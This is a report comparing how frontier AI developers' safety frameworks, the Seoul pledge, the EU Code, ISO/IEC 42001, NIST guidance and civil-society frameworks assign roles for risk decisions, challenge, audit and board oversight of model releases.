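Cohere is at the bottom of the table even though its framework specifies exactly who approves a product, which Meta's and Google DeepMind's do not. Commitment VI requires little else on roles. Cohere scores badly because SaferAI was looking for much more, such as clear criteria for the approval decision and other people to challenge and audit it. A company can therefore come close to keeping this part of the Seoul pledge and still get a very low score, which reflects how little the pledge requires as much as the company's own shortcomings.

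Most companies described in reasonable detail how they make release decisions, and nine of the twelve scored at least 50% for their go/no-go procedures. The frameworks were much weaker on giving someone the job of questioning a launch, with a median score of 0% for having an executive risk officer.

The companies' promises of continuous review differ mostly in how often the reviews happen. Microsoft promises to discuss improvements every six months. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon promise a review at least once a year, and G42 promises an annual review by outsiders. Meta, Naver and Cohere expect to update their frameworks but give no interval in the passages that METR quotes. These reviews cover the framework as a whole, so a company could focus on capability thresholds every time and never ask whether its risk owner has enough authority. Google DeepMind's annual review does assess whether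 the company has followed its framework.

Companies wrote least about resources. Anthropic's policy made its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing the allocation of sufficient resources, but the accountability passages that METR quotes give no budget, staff count or share of computing power for any company. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether the people in these roles have the means to do their jobs.

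### A problem of adoption or of innovation

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies and also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it copied the best provision among them for each criterion. They call this score the peer ceiling.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
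| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Governance has the highest ceiling and the largest gap. The researchers suggest that governance is an adoption problem, because risk officers, board committees and internal auditors have a long history elsewhere and AI companies could copy them. Risk analysis may be an innovation problem. There is less to copy because perhaps nobody yet knows how to state an acceptable level of risk from a frontier model, or how to measure whether a safeguard keeps the risk below that level.

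The study gives the ceiling for risk analysis as 39% in its summary but 28% in its discussion. The higher figure must be closer to the truth. OpenAI by itself scored 28% in this group, so a ceiling of 28% would mean that no other company beat it on any criterion, and several did. The overall ceiling of 54%, which is the average of the four group ceilings, also fits only the higher figure. Using 39%, the gap for risk analysis is twice as large as the discussion's figure implies, though still less than half the gap for governance.

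The medians support the adoption reading better than the ceilings do, because they are nearly the same in all four groups, between 16% and 21%. If a lack of known methods were the main obstacle, companies should have written much more about governance, where methods are plentiful, than about risk analysis. They did not, so something other than a lack of known methods must be limiting governance.

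But a ceiling of 75% is weaker evidence than it appears that good governance is achievable. It combines provisions from companies as different as G42, Naver, OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody has shown that these provisions would work together. Some of the contributing companies are also far from the frontier. Across all four groups, the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria comes from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The researchers point out that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises, because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

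Governance provisions are also easy to write. A company can quickly establish a risk committee on paper, but it has to do research before it can justify a probability of catastrophe. Because SaferAI scored whether a provision was present, not how good it was, some of the difference between 75% and 39% probably comes from how easy each is to put into words. The scores don't show whether the gap in actual practice is smaller or larger.

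The governance scores of large companies are also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft scored between 12% and 25%, although each is, or belongs to, a big listed group that has a board and auditors regardless of what its AI framework contains. Microsoft's framework mentions in one sentence that the company's internal audit and board oversight apply to it. Other companies may have similar arrangements that they left out, in which case part of the problem would be disclosure, and a few more paragraphs would fix it. But the existing auditors may never have looked at frontier risk, and then the frameworks would omit this oversight because it hasn't been done.

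The need for new science explains only some of the gaps in companies' risk analysis. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, which is a hard scientific problem for frontier models. But almost none described asking outsiders what level of risk would be acceptable, and consulting people requires no new science. Companies seem to have left out some parts of risk analysis for the same reason they left out parts of governance, whether that was cost, loss of freedom or neglect.

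The researchers are therefore probably right that governance is mainly an adoption problem, but this is less encouraging than it sounds. If a company has known about internal audit for decades and still does not promise it for its most dangerous models, the reason is usually a choice rather than the lack of a method, and publishing a better template may not change that choice.

### Frameworks replaced since the scoring

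Stelling and colleagues based Anthropic's leading score of 49% on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, Anthropic released version 3, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. The researchers describe that change but do not report whether the roles changed too, so the score should not be assumed to apply to version 3.

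Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge. Under Commitment IV, companies agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and Commitment VI requires them to adhere to that. The pledge's preamble does let companies change their approach, as long as they tell the public and give reasons. Anthropic met that procedural requirement by publishing extensive reasons, but it still weakened its promise not to develop or deploy such a model.

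Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and the scores reflect both revisions. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, so a reader could ask which one had approved a model. Version 3.0 replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function", and the researchers found no clear justification for such changes.

Anthropic's framework is the only one that the study reports was replaced after scoring closed. The other eleven companies may also have revised theirs, since the incidents and new legal duties of 2026 gave every company reasons to do so. Their scores describe governance provisions as they stood in 2025, so finding out who is responsible now means starting from the current text.

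Future versions will also carry more legal risk than the first ones. METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure its implementation. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law makes a company's description of its roles partly enforceable, which Commitment VI does not, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep that description short.

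## What civil-society frameworks ask of risk governance

SaferAI scored companies' governance under six headings from a framework that its own researchers published in February 2025. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer should identify, analyse and reduce severe risks, who in the company should make the decisions, and who should verify how those people make them.

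Risk management standards usually treat these questions as part of planning. Campos and colleagues instead give governance its own component, following the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Their reason is that AI lacks regulation and its risk management practices are still new.

### SaferAI's six components

The first component is decision-making. A designated senior manager owns each risk, and a senior committee makes the main decisions about risk. Managers agree in advance on rules for go/no-go decisions and on how to escalate warnings quickly when a risk changes. Campos and colleagues draw on enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of a company's risks together, which is common in large companies of every kind. These rules make it harder for a company to release a model without a clear decision to do so, or to improvise its standards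 just before launch.

The second component, advice and challenge, also comes from enterprise risk management. A chief risk officer runs the risk process but owns no risks, and a central risk department questions the risk owners' reasoning, tracks risks and prepares information for senior managers and the board. Without such people, Campos and colleagues argue, deadlines and performance targets are likely to take priority over safety. They say without qualification that the managers who decide must not be the people who advise, whereas the EU Code makes this separation only a condition of the presumption of compliance. Neither text lets the executive who objects veto a decision.

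The culture component is for most employees, who never sit on a risk committee but create risks and are often the first to notice them. Campos and colleagues take the idea of a risk culture from banking supervision and "just culture" from aviation, where it means that staff can report problems without retaliation. They add anonymous reporting and "tone at the top", meaning what senior leaders tell staff about risk and safety. They worry that bad news will gradually be lost on its way up, because managers at each level have reasons to report good news and hold back bad news. If each of four levels passes on half of the bad news it receives, only a sixteenth reaches the chief executive, who will then underestimate the risk even though no one has lied.

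The model for oversight is the listed company. American law has required listed companies to have an audit committee since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and financial firms often have a separate risk committee. Campos and colleagues want one board committee to focus on risk, because the board's job is to take a longer view than managers who must deliver this year's results. They also accept a body outside the board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

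Audit has a similar origin, since the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. The auditors may examine any process in the company, and reporting to the board's audit committee protects them from pressure by the teams they examine. Outside auditors provide technical expertise that the internal team lacks. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular checks a risk process can become "purely performative", meaning that staff still complete the forms and hold the meetings, but these no longer affect any decision.

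The last component is transparency, which should let regulators and the public judge whether a company manages its risks adequately. It too comes from the rules for listed companies, which must describe their risks and how they are run in their annual reports. These companies warn investors about what might harm the business, but Campos and colleagues argue that an AI developer should also disclose the harm its products might do to society. They would also require developers to report incidents to regulators or to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

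### How a risk register works

Campos and colleagues recommend that companies keep a risk register, a continuously updated list, open to all employees, of every risk the company has identified. The register shows people with risk duties what they must currently do in more detail than their job titles can.

Each entry relies on three ideas. The risk tolerance is the level of risk that the company commits not to exceed. A key risk indicator is a measurement used as a proxy for the risk, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous skills. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. If the key risk indicator reaches a certain threshold, the key control indicator must reach a matching one to keep the risk within the tolerance.

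Campos and colleagues list the fields of an entry but do not fill one in. The invented entry below builds on a fictional rule in their paper, under which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs level 3 security against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The other figures, the job titles and the dates are made up.

| Field | Example entry |
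|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals steal a model and use it for cyberattacks that cause over $500 million in damage |
| Risk owner | The vice-president for coding models, by name |
| Risk level of the riskiest model | 3% a year without safeguards; 1.5% with the present ones |
| Key risk indicator | Cybench score of 64%, against a threshold of 60% |
| Mitigation status and key control indicator | Security at level 2; level 3 required |
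| Link between the indicators | At a score of 60% or more, level 3 security, which should bring the risk down to 0.8% a year |
| Action plan | Vice-president: move the model to isolated storage by 31 March. Head of security: cut staff access by 30 April. Eight engineers for three months |

The entry shows that the company is breaking its own rule, because the model has passed the threshold for hacking skill and the security around it has not caught up. Under the framework, a developer that cannot reach the required level of control must pause development until it can. The vice-president can hardly claim the problem was someone else's. The chief risk officer has a specific issue to raise with her, and an auditor can check in April whether she moved the model by the date she gave.

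The entry doesn't specify who orders the halt if the vice-president fails to. Campos and colleagues make the halt mandatory but give only senior management the power to impose it. The entry covers only theft, but criminals can also misuse a model through the company's ordinary service. The owner would therefore need a second control indicator, such as the number of interactions each month in which users get around the safeguards.

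Someone also has to add the entries together. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a risk budget that the developer divides across different capabilities. If the company's total budget for this kind of damage were 1% a year, three owners who each kept their own risk at 0.5% would together exceed it, though each entry looked acceptable. The central risk department seems the natural choice to add up the risks, since no single owner has a reason to.

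### Borrowed roles and immature measurement

The main objection to this approach is that it borrows from industries, such as banking and aviation, that can measure their risks. The American aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Aircraft engineers can test parts and study long records of failures to check whether a design meets that standard. A developer has no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The 1.5% in the example entry would be an informed guess recorded as if it were a measurement, and an owner who wanted to release a model could look for experts whose guesses supported release.

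Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to risks in numbers "remains challenging", that researchers do not yet understand in detail how AI harms would unfold, and that present methods cannot rigorously show that a safeguard keeps risk within the tolerance. When SaferAI announced the framework on an online forum, it said it had not yet made it "fully adequate", so that people in the AI field could still read it easily. The measurement problem remains. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, came out of a workshop on the technical foundations of the subject.

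They propose using rougher methods until better ones exist. A company can describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability, for example no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It can estimate the steps towards that harm through a Delphi survey, in which experts give their estimates over several rounds. Companies now set their risk tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards. Stating it explicitly, based on such estimates, at least lets others see and dispute it.

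This answers only part of the objection. The simpler tolerance still contains a probability, which nobody knows how to verify. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the survey properly, but not that the 10% figure was even roughly accurate.

The objection is much weaker against the roles themselves. A company doesn't need a reliable probability of catastrophe to ensure that someone other than the person who wants a release also judges it. Poor measurement strengthens the case for separate roles, because when the evidence settles less, the decision depends more on who makes it. SaferAI's scoring of company policies fits this view, since Stelling and colleagues found that companies could copy much more from one another on governance than on risk analysis.

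Campos and colleagues also want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, partly because strong security takes time to build. They expect early work to reduce the commercial pressure to compromise in order to meet a release date. It also helps with doubtful numbers, because an owner who must set a threshold before the model is finished cannot choose it to fit that model's results.

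### The Shanghai framework and open-weight models

The next framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, comes from civil society only in a loose sense. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, which describes itself as an independent social enterprise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report that applies the framework, dates version 1.0 to July 2025 and credits Concordia AI with the report's biological and chemical risk evaluation.

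Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. Its section on internal governance covers risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability within the developer, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues summarise it in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a companion text for models that anyone can download. These are familiar bodies. The framework differs more from SaferAI's in tying the amount of governance to the danger of the model. It defines "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. The developer then places each model in one of three zones:

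- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model with standard measures.
- **Yellow:** the model needs stronger safeguards, and someone must authorise its deployment.
- **Red:** the developer must take extraordinary measures, such as restricting development or deployment.

Tse and colleagues do not say who gives the authorisation in the yellow zone, or whether the head of research could sit on the board that reviews her own model. This matters because placing a model in a zone takes considerable judgement. For open-weight models, they recommend weighing four factors together instead of testing each one separately: where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. That is realistic, but without a fixed test that a model can fail, someone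 who wants a release can argue over all four factors.

The companion text, from November 2026, also has a developer as co-author, with Concordia AI writing alongside Z.AI. Z.AI signed the Seoul pledge as Zhipu.ai and was one of the signatories without a published safety framework in METR's index. The text shows what staff at one Chinese developer are willing to recommend, though it is general guidance and does not commit Z.AI to anything.

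Their central point about roles is that a developer's internal governance is still necessary for open-weight models but no longer sufficient. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't withdraw them or monitor how others use them. Other people can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on. This weakens a protection that banks rely on, the ability to limit the damage from a mistake after finding it. If an internal auditor at a bank finds months later that the lending desk ignored its limits, the bank can stop making such loans and watch the existing ones more closely. An auditor who finds the same fault in the decision to publish a model can improve only the next decision, so objections and checks have to come before release to do any good for that model.

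Tse and colleagues therefore put most of the checking there. They say auditors should have full access to the model's weights and internal states, and testers should try to strip out its safeguards as an attacker would. If an open-weight model would surpass the best closed ones, they recommend the most intensive testing and a third-party audit. Developers should also test again after any material change, such as to the training data, the tools the model can use or the form of release, and should periodically review whether small increases in risk across several releases have added up to a large one.

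They cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave outsiders a chance to object before the release became irreversible. They rely on the company's own statement and don't mention who at Z.AI decided that the evaluations were good enough.

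Tse and colleagues argue that after a model's release, the companies that adapt, host or deploy it each need their own governance. They describe EU rules under which a company that changes a model significantly enough becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. This doesn't help much with an anonymous user who strips out the safeguards, and they leave open who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

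### The Berkeley profile

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, instead adapted existing standards. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025) builds on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for managing AI risk, and focuses on the problems developers of general-purpose models face. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes version 1.1 as the profile's first annual update and lists Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and Dan Hendrycks among its authors.

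In risk management, a profile is a version of a general standard for a particular field. A company that already follows NIST's standard can therefore add the Berkeley profile's guidance to its existing roles, while SaferAI's framework might require it to appoint a chief risk officer and set up an audit department. The profile also starts from NIST's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which treat governance as a subject of its own. But the standards it builds on are meant for organisations of every kind, many of which face no conflict between a research team's ambitions and public safety.

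### Who decides, who objects and who checks

SaferAI's framework and the two Chinese texts all leave the decision to release a model to the developer, but they limit that decision differently. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, and that a company should set its own only while no regulator does, after consulting the public. The Shanghai framework already contains red lines, so a developer that adopts it does not choose those limits, but it still judges whether a model has crossed them.

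The two frameworks also rely on different people to object. Campos and colleagues rely mainly on an executive inside the company, supported by a risk department and by staff who can report problems anonymously. Tse and colleagues mention review boards but write much more about outsiders, such as security partners before release and independent researchers afterwards. An outside researcher does not risk losing a job at the developer by objecting, and she can repeat the tests if the model's weights are open. However, she sees only the model, so she could not tell whether the chief executive had overruled a review board's doubts.

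The same difference appears in their approaches to auditing. In SaferAI's framework, auditors examine whether the company's risk process works and report to the board. The audits that Tse and colleagues describe in most detail examine the model, although they also cite industry guidance that recommends internal audits for monitoring failures and unsafe behaviour. Using both kinds of audit would cover more than either does alone, because a company with a sound process can still produce a dangerous model, and passing a model's tests does not show that the company would have acted on a bad result.

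### What the open-problems paper leaves out

Researchers from SaferAI, Concordia AI and the Berkeley centre behind the profile later worked together on *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unresolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They cover decisions on deployment and acceptable risk, but leave out governance to keep the paper manageable and say they may add it in a later version.

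Frameworks disagree about what "risk governance" means. Campos and colleagues define it as the rules on decisions, responsibilities, authority and accountability. They leave out communication and consultation, monitoring and review, and recording and reporting, which they say other frameworks present as "risk governance". A company that kept excellent records and consulted widely could have good governance in the other frameworks' sense even if its head of research decided everything alone.

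Ziosi and colleagues warn that where they list few problems, researchers may understand the area too poorly to state its problems clearly, so the omission does not show that governance is settled. They sort the problems they do list by cause: experts disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies have failed to apply accepted methods. The lack of a chief risk officer would probably fall under the third cause. Responsibility for an open-weight model that someone outside the company has altered is harder to classify, because there is no accepted method that the developer has failed to apply.

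## What frontier guidance adds to generic management standards

Rules on AI roles within companies existed before anyone wrote them for frontier models. The two best-known sources are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both address responsibility inside the organisation but let the organisation decide which roles exist and how independent they are.

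### What the generic standards ask

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns work, checks results and corrects mistakes. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, from a hospital with a diagnostic tool to a company that trains frontier models. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

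Most of the leadership duties fall on "top management", the people who direct the organisation at the highest level. They must provide resources, ensure that the management system achieves its intended results, and assign and communicate responsibilities for "relevant roles". The leadership clause specifies only two of these responsibilities, and one person can hold both: ensuring that the system conforms to the standard, and reporting on its performance to top management.

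The standard requires "designated management" to approve the plan for treating AI risks and accept whatever risk remains, but the organisation chooses whom to designate. Internal audits must be impartial, and their results go to "relevant managers". The standard defines a governing body, such as a board of directors, but gives it no duties. A separate list of controls includes allocating AI roles "according to the needs of the organization", but a company may leave out any listed control if it justifies this in writing.

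The Govern function in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for an organisation to document its roles and lines of communication so that they are clear to everyone. It also calls for executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, but doesn't specify which executive.

The companion playbook, NIST's *Govern*, goes further. It suggests separating the management of AI development from the management of testing, preventing conflicts of interest, and countering "market incentives" that get in the way of risk management. It explains that testers who report to risk managers or directly to executives may help counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon work after investing heavily in it. It also says organisations "can" set up board committees. But these are suggestions attached to a voluntary framework, and users may pick the parts that suit them.

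### The texts side by side

For the EU Code, the first four rows describe the arrangement under which a company is presumed to comply. The NIST column includes the playbook's suggestions.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU Code | Seoul pledge | SaferAI framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body that oversees | None required; top management reviews the system | Board committee, as an option | Board committee or independent body | None | Board risk committee or a body outside the board |
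| Named executive owner | "Designated management" accepts remaining risk | "Executive leadership", unspecified | Executives who run research or products | Roles required but not specified | A senior manager for each risk |
| Bar on combining roles | Only through the impartiality of audits | Suggested for development and testing | Monitoring executive may not run core business | None | Those who decide may not be those who advise |
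| Independent assurance | Internal audits, reported to "relevant managers" | Assessors who did not build the system | Internal audit or equivalent, reporting to the overseeing body | None required | Internal audit reporting to the board, plus outside auditors |
| Resources, including compute | Resources for the management system; a record of computing used for AI systems | Staff and budget for a designated officer, as an example | Suitable resources, including compute | "Sufficient resources" | Set out in the risk register's action plans |
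| Protection for dissent | Channel for concerns; guidance on protection from reprisals | Whistleblower policy suggested | Part of a healthy risk culture | None | Anonymous reporting without retaliation |
| Relief for small firms | Documentation can vary with size | Alternatives to the three lines | Simpler versions of every role except ownership | None | None |
| Disclosure | AI policy available to outsiders "as appropriate" | Disclosure policies suggested | Role allocation described to the AI Office | Public, with exceptions | Risks and governance public; incidents reported |

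The Seoul pledge is weaker on roles than ISO/IEC 42001 in several respects. The standard requires internal audits and includes a channel for staff concerns among its controls, while the pledge has neither. The pledge goes further only on disclosure, because a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without telling the public who is responsible.

The two texts that mention computing power do so for different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on recording the computing resources an AI system uses, which helps a company understand the system. The EU Code addresses whether the people who manage systemic risk have enough computing power to do so. This affects independence, because an executive who monitors risk is not very independent of the head of research if that person controls the chips needed to test the research team's model.

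### One person who owns, assesses and signs off

Suppose a developer's head of research is responsible for the risk that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her staff test the model and get a borderline result. She then decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and signs the form.

This arrangement can meet the role clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. The chief executive has assigned her these responsibilities, told the staff about them, and made her the manager who accepts remaining risk. An impartial auditor from another department finds that the company followed its own procedure and reports this to the relevant managers, including her. The chief executive sees the audit results at the next management review, but they list no problems.

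The developer could even take the chief executive out of this process. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system, and if the system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part. If the system covered only the research division, the head of research would be top management and could assign the roles, accept the risk and review how well the system was working.

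A strict auditor might still object, because the standard requires a process whose repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and an assessment run by someone who wants a particular answer may not be valid. But that clause is about method, so the auditor would have to infer a rule about independence.

NIST's framework comes closer to addressing the problem, but in its Measure function rather than its Govern function. It says regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. The head of research could satisfy this by borrowing evaluators from another team in her division. They did not build the model, but she still influences their pay and promotion. The playbook's suggestion to separate the management of development and testing would rule out this arrangement, if the company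 chose to follow it.

Among the frontier texts, the Seoul pledge would allow the arrangement, though its transparency commitment might reveal it. Because no executive outside research and products monitors the risk, the developer would lose the presumption of compliance under the EU Code and have to defend the arrangement to the AI Office. The SaferAI framework rules the arrangement out. It requires a chief risk officer who owns no risks, and it gives the main decisions to a senior committee.

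If the developer appointed a monitoring executive and met the other conditions, it could regain the presumption. But the Code would still let the head of research sign off on the risk over that executive's objection. Only SaferAI's framework, which no regulator enforces, takes that decision away from the head of research.

### What the Oxford-led comparison found

Frontier guidance looks less original beside standards that deal specifically with risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta mainly with ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The paper does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail because that standard covers a whole management system, of which risk management is only one component. Researchers at Oxford led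 the work, and several co-authors came from SaferAI, which promotes its own framework.

Both risk standards make top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing that work. Generic guidance therefore already separated the people who run a company from those who supervise them, although ISO/IEC 42001 makes little use of this distinction. Company frameworks were less consistent. Some gave responsibility to one person and others to a group, and only some contained even a hint of an oversight function.

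The standards also stress that risk management needs sufficient resources across the firm, which most of the company frameworks left vague or did not mention. The frameworks were better on serious incidents, since some included instructions for staff on how to report them, and on external testing, which the standards rarely cover.

Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to adapt responsibilities to different corporate structures. At Anthropic and OpenAI, frontier AI is the main product, so almost every senior executive has an interest in releasing it. Google, Microsoft and Meta have other large businesses, so they can more easily find an executive with no direct interest in a particular model, but that person may know little about it. The EU Code lets companies adapt roles to their structure but doesn't explain how to do it well.

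The comparison recommends that future standards give top management ultimate responsibility, clearly separate managerial and oversight functions, and call for adequate resources. It does not include an executive whose job is to challenge the risk owners. That role is probably the most distinctive thing the EU Code and SaferAI add to generic AI standards.

### What a certificate proves

Generic standards have a practical advantage over frontier texts, which have no certification scheme. A company can pay an outside body to inspect its management system and certify that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, and a national accreditation body can check that the certifier is competent. BSI, a British certifier, already markets a four-step certification process. Under the EU Code, the AI Office can ask signatories for documents, but nobody routinely visits developers to check whether their risk committees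 meet.

The standard is also easier to adopt. It has the same clause structure as widely used standards for information security and quality, so a company that follows those can extend its existing procedures to AI. It doesn't require a start-up to hire a chief risk officer. This flexibility is sensible for the many organisations that use AI without training frontier models. A hospital with an AI scheduling tool, for example, has little need for a separate executive to challenge the person responsible for the tool.

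But the certificate shows less about independence than a customer might assume. Certification auditors usually begin with the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies leaving out the rest. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that many regard this as the most important document for certification. The company can justify leaving out a control on the grounds that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary. In the example of the head of research, her own staff carried out that assessment, so they could supply the reason for leaving out the channel colleagues might use to report concerns about her.

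BSI advertises the standard as providing "board-level visibility into AI risks" and defined roles at every level of the organisation. A well-run company could use it to achieve both, but the standard does not require anyone to report to the board, so directors of a certified company may not have heard about a borderline test result.

A developer could combine the two kinds of guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal auditors to check whether the management system meets "the organization's own requirements" as well as the standard's. If the developer added the Code's separation of roles to its own requirements, its auditors would have to check whether it was following them, and the certifier could ask to see the findings. The Code's roles would then get some of the outside inspection they now lack, but the developer could later delete the requirement and keep its certificate.

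### New work on standards

European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001. The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), carries the prefix "EN", which marks a European standard, and is still meant for organisations of any size or type. Following the standard brings the AI Act's presumption of conformity only if the EU also publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal.

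NIST is revising version 1.0 of its framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a profile on critical infrastructure. The profile is for operators that use AI in services such as power supply, so it is unlikely to settle who should challenge the head of research at a frontier developer.

Ziosi and colleagues' February 2026 survey of open problems still described ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 as mainly addressing narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Change may be slow, because ISO reviews its standards every five years. Gomez and colleagues reported a pace of one major model every 110 days, at which developers would release about sixteen between reviews. A standard that specified tests for dangerous capabilities would be out of date long before its next review. Rules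 about roles are better suited to this timetable, since a rule that the owner of a risk may not be its only judge would still apply to each new model.

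## Oversight by boards and other independent bodies

The EU Code puts an oversight body above the executives who own a risk, the executive who monitors them and the auditors who check their work. The body's members supervise the people who manage risks and test models, usually at a few meetings a year, so their influence depends on what information they receive and what they can do with it.

### What the Code says about the overseeing body

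To be presumed compliant, a company must assign oversight either to a committee of the management body in its supervisory function (in an American company, a committee of the board) or to one or more "suitable independent bodies", such as a council outside the board.

Samwald and colleagues do not define independence for such a council. Their glossary defines "independent external", which rules out any financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but the Code uses that term for outside evaluators and security reviewers. If the chief executive chose and paid the council's members, the council could therefore still claim to qualify as independent, and the AI Office would have to argue that it was not "suitable".

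Directors also have legal powers that members of an outside council lack. Several large American developers are Delaware corporations, whose directors have a right to inspect the company's books and records for purposes related to their role. A council member can see only what the company agrees to show. The Code does not fill this gap, because Commitment 8 gives the overseeing body no right to demand documents, question staff or hire its own experts.

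Under Commitment 8, the only report that must reach the overseers is an assurance provider's judgement on whether the company's risk processes are adequate. The Code does not require anyone to send them test results, Model Reports or news of an incident. A company has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, but its own risk committee might not learn of it until the next scheduled meeting.

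Commitment 8 does not specify how often the overseers must meet. The closest thing to a schedule is the yearly assessment of the company's Safety and Security Framework. At the release pace that Gomez and colleagues reported, a committee that met only to discuss that assessment would miss about three major models between meetings. Even quarterly meetings would be about thirteen weeks apart, long enough for a company to complete the Code's usual four weeks of testing and release a model between meetings.

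### Being informed, approving and vetoing

Suppose a head of research wants to release a model that had a borderline result on a test of whether it can help people make biological weapons. The options open to the board's risk committee depend on whether it has a right to be informed, to approve or to veto.

If the committee only has a right to be informed, it can see the result and ask questions but cannot stop the release. This right still has some value, because an executive who knows that directors will read the result has a reason to prepare a good defence of the decision, and directors who find the defence weak can press for changes before the next model.

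If a release needs the committee's approval, a cancelled meeting or an unanswered question delays it, so the burden of getting a decision falls on the people who want to release the model. But directors who must approve every model may start to do so as a matter of routine, and they become partly responsible for decisions they are supposed to judge independently.

If the committee has a veto, the company releases the model on schedule unless the committee stops it, so the committee must hear about a borderline result early enough to act. A late veto can still work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw the model, but it has no use once the company has published the weights.

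The Code guarantees overseers only information about whether processes are adequate. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks also leave unclear who has the final decision or a right of veto.

Some bodies have the more indirect power to choose the people who make decisions. This power works slowly, because a new director cannot recall a model that has already been released. It can also fail when a board uses it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023, but he was back five days later.

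### Board committees in the companies' frameworks

Few of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored described a board committee with a clear role in risk decisions. OpenAI and Naver scored 90% on this criterion and Anthropic 25%. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

A company with a good risk committee may still be poorly governed elsewhere. Naver has such a committee, but its overall governance score was only 18%, so its directors would have few of the people who usually keep a risk committee informed. Anthropic had the best overall governance score but scored poorly on board oversight, probably because its best-known overseer is a trust outside the board.

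The table shows what the frameworks of 2025 gave each body.

| Company | Overseeing body | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, with the full board | Can require reports; the board can reverse a decision |
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee | Decides on the risks that a working group raises |
| Anthropic | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Informed before release |
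| Microsoft | The board, in one sentence | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not specified |
| G42 | A "Frontier AI Governance Board" | Oversees models, but its members are senior staff |
| Meta | None named | None stated; a leadership team approves releases |
| xAI | None named | None stated |

G42's "board" would not count as a management body in its supervisory function, despite its name. The three internal councils that Google DeepMind's framework once named would not count either.

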